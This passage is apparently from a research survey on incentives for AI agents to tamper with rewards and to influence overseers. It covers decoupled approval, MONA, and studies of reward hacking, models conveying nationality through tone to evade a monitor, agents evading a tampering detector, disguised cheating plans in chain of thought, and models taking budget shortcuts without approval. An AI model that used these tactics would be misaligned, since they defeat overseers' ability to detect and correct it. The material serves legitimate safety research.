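Some learners failed even when T was 1, so that the outer loop covered only a single step. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5 and the others 0, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. On the next step the new defector earns 0.5, but the first one earns −0.5 because it defected on the previous step. If we apply the same rule for a few more steps, both defectors earn −0.5, the outer loop replaces them with cooperators,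 and all five cooperate again.

This suggests that the incentive could return if the outer loop optimises over a longer period, or if it picks up a correlation between a learner's present policy and its recent actions. Krueger and colleagues tested each possibility separately. To test the first, they used an outer loop that followed the gradient of the total reward over the interval. Learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

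For the second, they used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on later rewards. This learner averages the rewards that followed each action. If it had cooperated and defected equally often on previous steps, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and it would defect. But it usually repeats its last action. Repeated cooperation earns 0, while repeated defection earns −0.5, which lowers the average for defecting until the learner cooperates again.

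Q-learning failed in 10 of 30 runs. In three of the first five, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time, and the failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The failures depended on how Krueger and colleagues initialized the learner, with an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and its previous action set to "cooperate". Without such a start, it always learned to defect, so one in three isn't an estimate of how often Q-learning fails in general.

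### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping to hide the incentive again. They run several copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place.

If the previous occupant cooperated with probability c′, the present learner's expected reward is

c′ − c/2 − 1/2

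A learner that cooperates now only lowers its own reward, so the outer loop favours defectors. This requires that the copies of the environment don't influence one another. There should also be more learners than steps in an interval, so that no learner returns to a copy it has changed before the outer loop compares the learners.

Context swapping brought cooperation close to its level without population-based training. The main exception was a population of 10 with T = 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Q-learning with swapping passed in every run.

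### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a user arrives, and the recommender predicts which type of article they will click on and puts it at the top of the page. This has two effects:

- Users of that type become more or less likely to visit, depending on how much the top article interests them.
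- Their interest in that type of article increases, whatever it is.

The recommender can become more accurate by learning what users like, by driving away users who are hard to predict, or by making users' interests more predictable. The experiment used 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the site. Every 10 steps, population-based training replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate.

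Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience and its interests faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Better predictions alone could explain some of this, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those under population-based training caused more change, while at low accuracy they caused less. This suggests that only fairly accurate recommenders learned to respond to the incentive.

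Context swapping didn't help here. The copies of the site drifted apart, so a recommender that moved between them kept encountering audiences that needed different recommendations. Swapping mostly slowed learning in recommenders trained without population-based training, and it had no significant effect on the drift in those trained with it.

Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives, which leave out the effects of an action that travel through a delicate state. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as robust, reasoning that a site may fairly win visitors by serving them well. They changed only the score that the outer loop used to choose which recommenders to copy, computing clicks with inserted interests instead of the users' actual ones. They took the inserted interests from the start of the run, from a simulation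 of random recommendations, or from a rule that made each user type's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step.

Across 100 random seeds and 2,000 steps, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary population-based training. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, training took less than 15% longer, and loyalty changed at its usual rate, as Farquhar and colleagues had intended.

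None of the versions stopped the drift in users' interests. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because the simulated users always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender causes more, because it shows the same topics more often. Removing the incentive to control users' interests therefore doesn't keep those interests stable in this simulation.

In these runs, context swapping slowed the recommenders' learning at first, which also slowed the drift. Later it made them more accurate and ended with more drift, so a test that stopped early would have made it look successful.

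The incentive's effect depends on the parameters the designers chose. Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern only when the user types were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual users' interests. They call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality".

### Separating the rated action from the executed one

Just as a recommender can raise its accuracy by changing its users, an agent trained on approval can raise its ratings by changing the device that records them. Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to prevent this. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and sends the other, called the query, to the overseer. The rating of the query makes the agent more or less likely to choose that action in future. The agent doesn't have to wait for a rating before it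 acts, as it would with human-in-the-loop approval.

Suppose an agent chooses between "work" and "tamper" with probability 0.5 each. Work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but carrying out "tamper" changes the device so that every rating reads 2. The agent receives these ratings:

| Action the overseer rates | Agent carries out "work" | Agent carries out "tamper" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
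| Work | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Tamper | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |

Under ordinary approval, the overseer always rates the action that the agent carries out. Work gets a rating of 1 and tampering gets 2, so training favours tampering. Under decoupled approval, tampering corrupts half the ratings of each action. Work then averages 1.5 and tampering 1.0, so training favours work.

The lead shrinks as the agent tampers more often. If it carries out "tamper" with probability p, the averages differ by 1 − p. If it always tampers, every rating is 2, so the agent learns nothing, and no other method could recover the overseer's opinion from those ratings.

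Uesato and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that tampering adds an amount to the rating that may depend on the state resulting from the action, but not on the query. In our example, "tamper" would then add 2 instead of overwriting the rating. The average ratings would be 2.0 for work and 1.0 for tampering, which preserves the true difference of 1. Ordinary approval would still favour tampering, with a rating of 2 compared with 1 for work.

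Under this assumption, they prove that policy-gradient training gets the same update on average as it would with honest ratings. If k is the query, δ(s, k) its true rating and c the amount that tampering adds, the average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

We can factor out c because the agent draws the two actions independently. The last factor is always zero, since raising the probability of one action lowers the others by the same total amount. Tampering therefore adds noise to the updates but doesn't bias them in any direction.

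For Q-learning, they prove a result about where training ends up. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, then with probability 1

Q(s, k) − Q(s, k′) → δ(s, k) − δ(s, k′)

for any two actions k and k′. The estimates themselves may be too high, but the agent ranks the actions as the overseer does. This assumes accurate ratings.

Uesato and colleagues think their assumption about tampering is too strong for many real settings. An action might raise only its own rating, for example by persuading the overseer that it is good. Suppose "tamper" adds 4 to ratings of "tamper" and nothing to ratings of "work". If the agent tampers half the time, the average ratings are 2 for tampering and 1 for work, so decoupled approval favours tampering. If it tampers less than a quarter of the time, work has the higher average. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still avoid tampering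 when such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

### A correlation that brings tampering back

The Q-learning result also needs a correction, for a reason similar to the one behind the failures in the prisoner's dilemma. The two actions are independent at each step, but both depend on the current policy, which changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering.

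Suppose the agent chooses "tamper" with probability 0.9 during half of its training and 0.1 during the other half, and tampering adds 10 to every rating. Nine in ten queries about tampering come from the first half, when the ratings are usually inflated. The average rating is therefore 8.2 for queries about tampering and 2.8 for queries about work. Tampering looks better, even though a query about work had the higher expected rating at every step.

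The correction gives more weight to queries that the policy was unlikely to choose. Both halves of training then count equally for each action, and the averages become 5 for tampering and 6 for work.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a tiny environment with two states and two actions, where tampering also added 10. They ran each method 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the agent preferred the right action more than 80% of the time. Decoupled Q-learning reached this threshold in 98% of runs with the correction and 15% without it, while ordinary approval never reached it. A diagram of one decision with a fixed policy would be the same for both decoupled versions.

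The experiments also used 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions. An agent succeeded if it earned more than 80% of the true return of the agent that supplied the ratings. Policy-gradient training succeeded in all 1,000 environments with decoupled approval and in 35% of them with ordinary approval.

### Tampering in a three-dimensional world

Most simulators send rewards to the agent through a channel that it can't tamper with. *REALab* (2020) describes a platform that stores feedback in objects inside the simulated world. In the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, the distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so the agent could change it by pushing or throwing the blocks.

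The agent's main task was to collect apples. Small apples in a large room were worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points was behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor, and taking it ended the episode. The best plan was therefore to collect the small apples first. The ratings came from a network trained with secure rewards and were not designed to penalize tampering. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and recorded feedback ever differed by more than 10.

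| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
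| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, standard reinforcement learning | 6% | 14.8 |
| Secure rewards, with the tampering penalty | 2% | 14.4 |
| Secure demonstrations, behavioural cloning | 8% | 14.0 |
| Secure demonstrations, DAgger | 8% | 14.0 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, but it still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. This is a rough estimate of how much tampering to expect as a side effect of collecting apples. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient produced the same rate.

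Much of the improvement came from scoring actions one at a time. Agents trained on ordinary approval didn't go looking for the blocks, but threw or carried them when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling reduced this further. The results average only two training runs per method, but tampering rates differed by less than 3% between runs for every method except standard reinforcement learning. The drop from 18% to 6% is much larger than that variation. The rise in return from 13.4 to 13.7 is not meaningful, since returns could differ by almost 1 between runs.

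The tampering penalty shows how a good detector can fail once an agent trains against it. When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on a separate agent, it caught every episode with tampering. But the agent that trained with the penalty eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of its episodes.

In a second task, where agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, decoupling made little difference. Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning tampered in 68% of episodes, while those trained with ordinary or decoupled approval tampered in between 1% and 3%. The ratings came from a network that had learned to avoid tampering, so even an agent that was always rated on its own actions had less reason to touch the blocks.

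These agents trained for about 100 million steps on ratings from a network. People couldn't rate nearly that many actions, and they would have to judge actions that the agent proposed but never carried out. Uesato and colleagues note that this may be harder than judging actions after seeing their results.

### Later tests

Work from 2026 mostly tests related designs instead of repeating these experiments. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examines MONA, a method that trains an agent myopically on approval from a far-sighted overseer. In the test environment, an agent can block a camera and score twice for one task. Heath did not do an independent full-scale run, but used the original researchers' released data to confirm the published finding that ordinary reinforcement learning exploited this in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none.

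Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best agent never exploited the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the agent trained with the perfect overseer. It trained for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. Since it had barely learned the task, it may not have learned to exploit the camera either, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

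Two other studies gave agents a shortcut to their own reward signal. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), the experimenters calculated that an optimal policy would tamper once or twice and still reach the goal within 13 steps. However, all 80 trained agents across four set-ups met the criterion for tampering, and in one set-up only 1 of 20 agents solved the task when tampering was possible, compared with 20 of 20 when it wasn't. The agents tampered, as the incentive implied, but an analysis of the optimal policy would have greatly underestimated the damage.

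*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar collapse, with the number of agents that solved the task falling from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20 after the experimenters added a tampering button. But near the end of training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choices. The experimenters therefore regard the loss of performance as better evidence than the label "tampering". A shortcut can disrupt an agent's training and cause it to fail even if the agent no longer uses the shortcut at the end.

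Small environments are good for showing that a mechanism works, because experimenters can change one part and keep the rest the same. The prisoner's dilemma experiment shows that selection can reverse a myopic learner's behavior, and the block experiment shows that a neural network can discover tampering by trial and error. But the experimenters made tampering advantageous and gave the agents the means to do it. The 78% tampering rate applies to agents in a room with two movable blocks and doesn't indicate how often a large commercial system would find a similar opportunity.

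The same problem affects experiments on bigger models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that one study of reward tampering in language models first trained them on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, a sequence that might not occur in ordinary development. To estimate how common tampering is, researchers would need to look for it in training runs not designed to produce it.

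## Experiments and observations with language models

Agents in small simulated worlds learn from scratch, so their behavior comes mostly from the objective and the environment. Language models already have habits and knowledge from training on huge amounts of text, which makes it harder to tell how a later training objective affects their behavior. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that train copies of one model with the same rewards and change only how far into the future those rewards count.

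### Training one step at a time

Heath's experiments with learned overseers built on a method from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step i, the agent's reward is

r_i = r_i^I + r_i^A

where r_i^I is the immediate reward for the action and r_i^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. MONA's objective is myopic, so any long-range planning has to come from the overseer's foresight.

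In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can raise later rewards through

action → later states → later rewards

MONA cuts this path by not counting the later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues use the graphical test to prove that the agent then has no instrumental control incentive on any later state or reward. The diagram still allows such an incentive on the state immediately after the action, the immediate reward and the approval. An agent can therefore still gain by making an overseer wrongly believe that its action is a good idea.

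Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. MONA is meant to prevent only hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended mainly on the fraction of the tests it passed. The first model could therefore make this reward easier to earn by writing correct but trivial tests.

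The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much as the program's reward. To see what each method favours, suppose both kinds of test get a grade of 0.9, and the model's program passes 60% of varied tests and all trivial ones:

| Tests | Weighted grade | Program's reward | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

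If we keep the grade for trivial tests but run the program on the varied ones, the total falls from 1.09 to 0.69. The difference of 0.40 is the effect of controlling the later tests.

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, ten times with each method. After about 500 training steps, the models with ordinary training typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, every test used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so the program passed them all by returning its input. This earned slightly more reward than calling Python's sorting function, because the call takes eight more characters and the reward included a penalty of 0.002 per character. A model trained with MONA called the sorting function. Ordinary training led to higher measured rewards, but MONA led to programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

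The table shows a tie under MONA, so the objective doesn't favour varied tests either. The models probably wrote varied tests because they already tended to, and MONA gave them no incentive to stop. If the grader gave trivial tests 0.95 because they were less likely to contain mistakes, MONA would favour trivial tests too. Farquhar and colleagues describe another hack, in which the program recognises each tested input and returns the expected output. MONA can't prevent this hack because it takes only one step.

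They also had to tell the models to act as a "bad programmer", because Gemini was already too good at these problems to improve much. They believe this affected how the models explored and learned. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often ordinary training on programming problems would lead to trivial tests.

### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

In a second experiment, the model read an invented loan application and summarised it. It then read only the summary and accepted or rejected the applicant. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary, and the model got 1 point for a decision that matched the label and −1 for one that did not.

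The designers biased the labels by marking every Welsh applicant "accept" and every English applicant "reject". A rule based on income and expenses matched the label only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per application on average, compared with 1 point for a model that used it.

With ordinary training, models scored well above 0.4 while receiving almost no penalties from the monitor. They conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. Given two applicants with the same finances, a model described the Welsh one favourably and questioned whether the English one could afford the loan. To confirm that nationality caused the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the label. The ordinarily trained models' scores fell sharply,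 while models trained with MONA scored about 0.4 before and after the change.

MONA worked here because it cut the path

summary → decision → reward for the decision

The model could still learn to make good decisions from a neutral summary, but training no longer rewarded it for slanting the summary to make those decisions easier.

How the code developed also suggests that ordinary training follows this path. Early on, the slanted summaries influenced even an untrained copy of the model, so the trained model didn't need to learn a special way of reading them. Later, the trained model got better at reading its own summaries, while the untrained copy's decisions got worse. The same network wrote the summaries at one step and read them at another, and the two behaviors had adapted to each other.

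### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues then made a change that brought the hacking back. They gave each summary to a frozen model, let it decide on the loan, and used the reward for its decision as the approval. The training was still myopic, since each summary was scored without credit for the trained model's own later decision. But the diagram now contained a new path:

summary → frozen model's decision → approval

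The trained models quickly learned to slant their summaries so that the frozen model would make the profitable decision. The control incentive therefore depends on whether a path through the consequences leads to the score, even if the developers call the score "approval".

According to the MONA paper, approval is safest when the overseer asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. This restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. The overseer could instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, which allows more ambitious plans. If the overseer lets the agent finish and then bases approval on the result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

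Asking a better forecaster can also reopen the path. Suppose the overseer approves loan summaries based on a prediction market's forecast of their reward. Traders who notice the slanted tone will correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer will approve the summary without learning why the predicted reward is high.

Heath's learned overseer avoided this by using two models, one to estimate the probability of intended behaviour and one to estimate the probability of hacking. Its approval was the first estimate minus the second. This method may not be available in practice, because training the second model requires examples of hacking that someone has already recognised. The zero hacking rate in those runs is therefore little evidence of how overseers would handle a hack they don't understand, which is the case MONA was designed for.

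### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

In the loan experiment, MONA scored up to 0.6 points per application below a perfect score. The designers intended this loss, because earning those points required discrimination. But the same restriction can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder, and an overseer who agreed would have given it low approval.

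They prove that MONA loses no performance if the approval is perfect. If r_i^A equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy, choosing the best action at each step is also optimal over the whole task. If the approval comes from an expert's expected future reward instead, the agent does at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore do better than imitation, but how much better depends on the quality of the approval. In early 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought monitoring would be enough.

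Experiments in the grid world with the camera tested how far ahead an agent can safely plan. With a longer planning horizon, the agent was more likely to block the camera and collect two rewards. When approval was inaccurate, however, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Another run started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. In that run, MONA did more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

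Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid long hacks, because a hack's first step might look good for other reasons. A longer horizon also doesn't always lead to a higher total reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

Training doesn't always produce the behavior an incentive favors. In one unsuccessful experiment, two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the models tried several ways of sharing information, such as encoding the most they could pay in the digits of a bid, but eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues think the most likely reason was a problem with the learning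 setup.

### Misaligned answers from narrow fine-tuning

Unlike MONA, supervised fine-tuning on fixed text leaves no influence over the future in the diagram, because the developers score the model's answers against text that already exists. Yet Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on narrow data, such as insecure code, can make it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

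*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes this finding and another example. The experimenters fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers on an open-ended evaluation rose from 0.0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The financial examples contain no answers to the unrelated questions, so something other than the loss has to determine how the model answers them, as with the two bank forecasters. This differs from the imitator that copied its managers' habit of hoarding machines, because the hoarding was in the records and a good imitator had to reproduce it.

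Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to see whether training could find a network that learned the narrow task but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong run that did so with a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that broad misalignment doesn't depend on one particular schedule, although a narrow solution might still exist.

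They also found that the model's internal activations on the evaluation questions, measured before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. The fine-tuning changed the activations in similar ways for training and evaluation questions. One plausible explanation is that the network uses some of the same internal features for both, so learning to give bad financial advice also changes its answers on other subjects.

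The experimenters who fine-tuned Llama tried to reverse the change by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. The vector represented honesty and came from the model before fine-tuning. Two versions of this method raised the honesty test score to 79.4% and 74.6%, both higher than before fine-tuning. But they undid only part of the damage, since 24.2% and 20.8% of the answers in the other evaluation were still misaligned.

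None of this contradicts the theorem, because the model gained nothing during fine-tuning by influencing anyone. It might still try to influence people after training. But a model that recommends something harmful isn't necessarily trying to control anything. To find out whether the fine-tuned model is, researchers would have to give it tools and see what it does with them.

### Comparing stages of training

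If rewarding outcomes creates control incentives, we might expect models with more outcome-based training to seek more control. He et al. (2025) built the InstrumentalEval benchmark to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, self-replication and pretending to be aligned.

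Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the models may also differ in size, training text and safety training, and may respond differently to the same prompt. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) avoided some of these problems by testing successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think.

The model first went through supervised fine-tuning. It then learned from pairs of responses which one to prefer, and finally went through reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic checker, for example for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Another language model judged whether each response to the benchmark showed instrumental reasoning:

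| Version of the model | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The final version gave fewer such responses than the earlier version, taken after supervised fine-tuning. On 13 tasks only the earlier version showed instrumental reasoning, and on three only the final version did. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell similarly, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

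The early rise, from 25.0% to a peak of 46.1% at step 200, is less certain. The rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275, and with 76 tasks, each response changes it by 1.3 percentage points. Part of the peak may be chance, since it is the highest of 16 measurements. Most of the rise also came before reinforcement learning began.

At first sight, the fall seems to contradict the idea that outcome training encourages control. But the relevant outcome was whether a checker accepted an answer:

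response → checker → reward

In this diagram, the model can't increase its reward by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Alparslan and colleagues similarly suggest that rewards for correct mathematics or code give little direct incentive for these strategies. An experiment in which gaining resources increased the reward might have a different result.

The benchmark also measures what a model writes about imaginary situations. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The model is then asked for its plans, including steps "that humans may not immediately notice". If it proposes something underhand, it may just be responding to that wording.

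Alparslan and colleagues found that prompts with harmful wording did not explain the trend, but other features of the test might still matter. They limited each response to 1,024 tokens, so if later versions reasoned for longer, some responses might have ended before reaching a plan. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of responses on average. Agreement rose to 88% for the final version, but two judges agree more easily when both find few cases. For these reasons, the direction of the change is more reliable than any of the percentages.

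### Testing what a model acts for

To explain why a model gave suspicious responses, we need evidence about that model's own reasons. Counting the responses doesn't provide it. Neither does finding an instrumental control incentive, because the incentive is a property of an objective and an environment, and the model may have learned some other goal.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal definition of intention based on an agent's reasons for its decision. Causal Incentives, a research group that uses causal models to study agents, says the paper connects intent to a description of behaviour that researchers can apply to language models. This is useful because researchers can often change a model's situation and see what it does, even when they can't interpret its internals.

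The idea resembles the nested counterfactual. Suppose an assistant moves money from another team's budget, which prevents a service from shutting down. If it moved the money to keep the service running, it should not move the money when the transfer wouldn't prevent the shutdown. If it still does, keeping the service running probably wasn't its reason. To test this, we change the effect of the transfer and keep the rest of the situation as similar as possible.

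Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) made such a comparison in *Instrumental Choices*. They placed ten language models in seven simulated workplaces, each with an official way to do the task and a shortcut. For example, a model might have to keep a cloud service from slowing down after its budget ran short. The model could run the service on fewer machines and request more money, or take credits from another team without the required approval.

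They tested eight versions of each workplace and ran every model three times in each, which makes 210 runs per version. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. These four versions show the effect of usefulness and of having an alternative:

| Shortcut | Official route | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden and useful | Open | 4 of 210 |
| Forbidden and useful | Blocked | 37 of 210 |
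| Permitted and useful | Open | 17 of 210 |
| Permitted but useless | Open | 1 of 210 |

The last two rows come closest to testing intention, because the shortcut was permitted in both. Making the shortcut useless lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points, which suggests that the models usually took it because it helped with the task. Telling them that success was critical did not change the rate.

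Blocking the official route had the largest effect. In one such run, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. In the same situation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported that it was still short of money and left the task unfinished. A later review confirmed 83 cases as deliberate shortcuts towards the task. In 74 of them, the model had tried the official route first.

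These results suggest that the models acted for the sake of the task, but don't show that any of them valued resources, its own survival or a high training reward. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. They also warn that earlier studies of models resisting shutdown may have measured confusion about instructions. In a follow-up with two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts on blocked tasks from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18.

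The results don't identify the effect of any training objective. The two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none, but these models differ in their training data, objectives and safety training, among other things. To find out whether the objective caused the difference, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different objectives and give all of them this test.

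### Rewards outside the developer's diagram

The diagram for a training run includes only the rewards that the developers use. If training produces a model that pursues rewards in general, the model may also respond to rewards that the developers never considered. Wei Dai warned of one such case, in which hostile people might gain control of an oracle's labels.

Suppose a company trains an assistant with MONA, so that each action earns only immediate approval. After deployment, someone offers to retrain the assistant with very high rewards if it leaks a file. The company's diagram has no arrow from the leak to a reward, but the assistant may believe that leaking would be rewarded. Whether it leaks the file depends on what it learned to care about and whether it believes the offer. If nothing like this happened in training, we can't predict its choice from a low training loss. Farquhar and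 colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method, since a model with a character of its own might pursue hacks that its training doesn't encourage.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much effort agents can put into influencing a score. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents already had a way to cheat on their evaluation, and then worked together for days to make the scorer accept it.

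This is what we would expect from agents that act to get a good verdict from a scorer. We can't tell which part of their training made them do so, because nobody compared them with copies trained on a different objective. Such a comparison would also have to separate the effect of training from the effect of instructions to succeed.

### Hiding a model's reasoning from its grader

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this chain of thought for signs of cheating. If an automatic grader reads it too, the reasoning can affect the reward in two ways:

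- reasoning → grader → reward
- reasoning → answer → grader → reward

Hiding the reasoning from the grader cuts the first path. The second remains, because the reasoning still influences the answer that the grader scores.

To see what difference this makes, suppose an honest answer earns 6 points and a successful cheat earns 9. A grader that can read the reasoning subtracts 5 points if the model openly plans to cheat:

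| Behaviour | Grader reads the reasoning | Grader sees only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 6 | 6 |
| Cheating, with an open plan | 4 | 9 |
| Cheating, with a disguised plan | 9 | 9 |

If the grader reads the reasoning, the policy that earns the most reward is to cheat and disguise the plan. If the grader sees only the answer, cheating still increases the reward but disguising the plan does not, so people who read the reasoning are more likely to discover the cheating. However, if they lower the reward because of what they find, the reasoning affects the reward again, which restores the incentive to disguise the plan.

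Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will be candid. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training it to write answers that conceal something might also change how it reasons. A model may also leave something out for other reasons. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so that the model earned more for mentioning nationality. It still avoided mentioning nationality and conveyed it through tone instead. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

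The accident also shows why the second path matters. The model slanted its summaries because this helped it make profitable decisions, not because of the monitor, so removing the monitor would not have stopped it. MONA prevented the slanting by no longer crediting the summary with the decision's reward.
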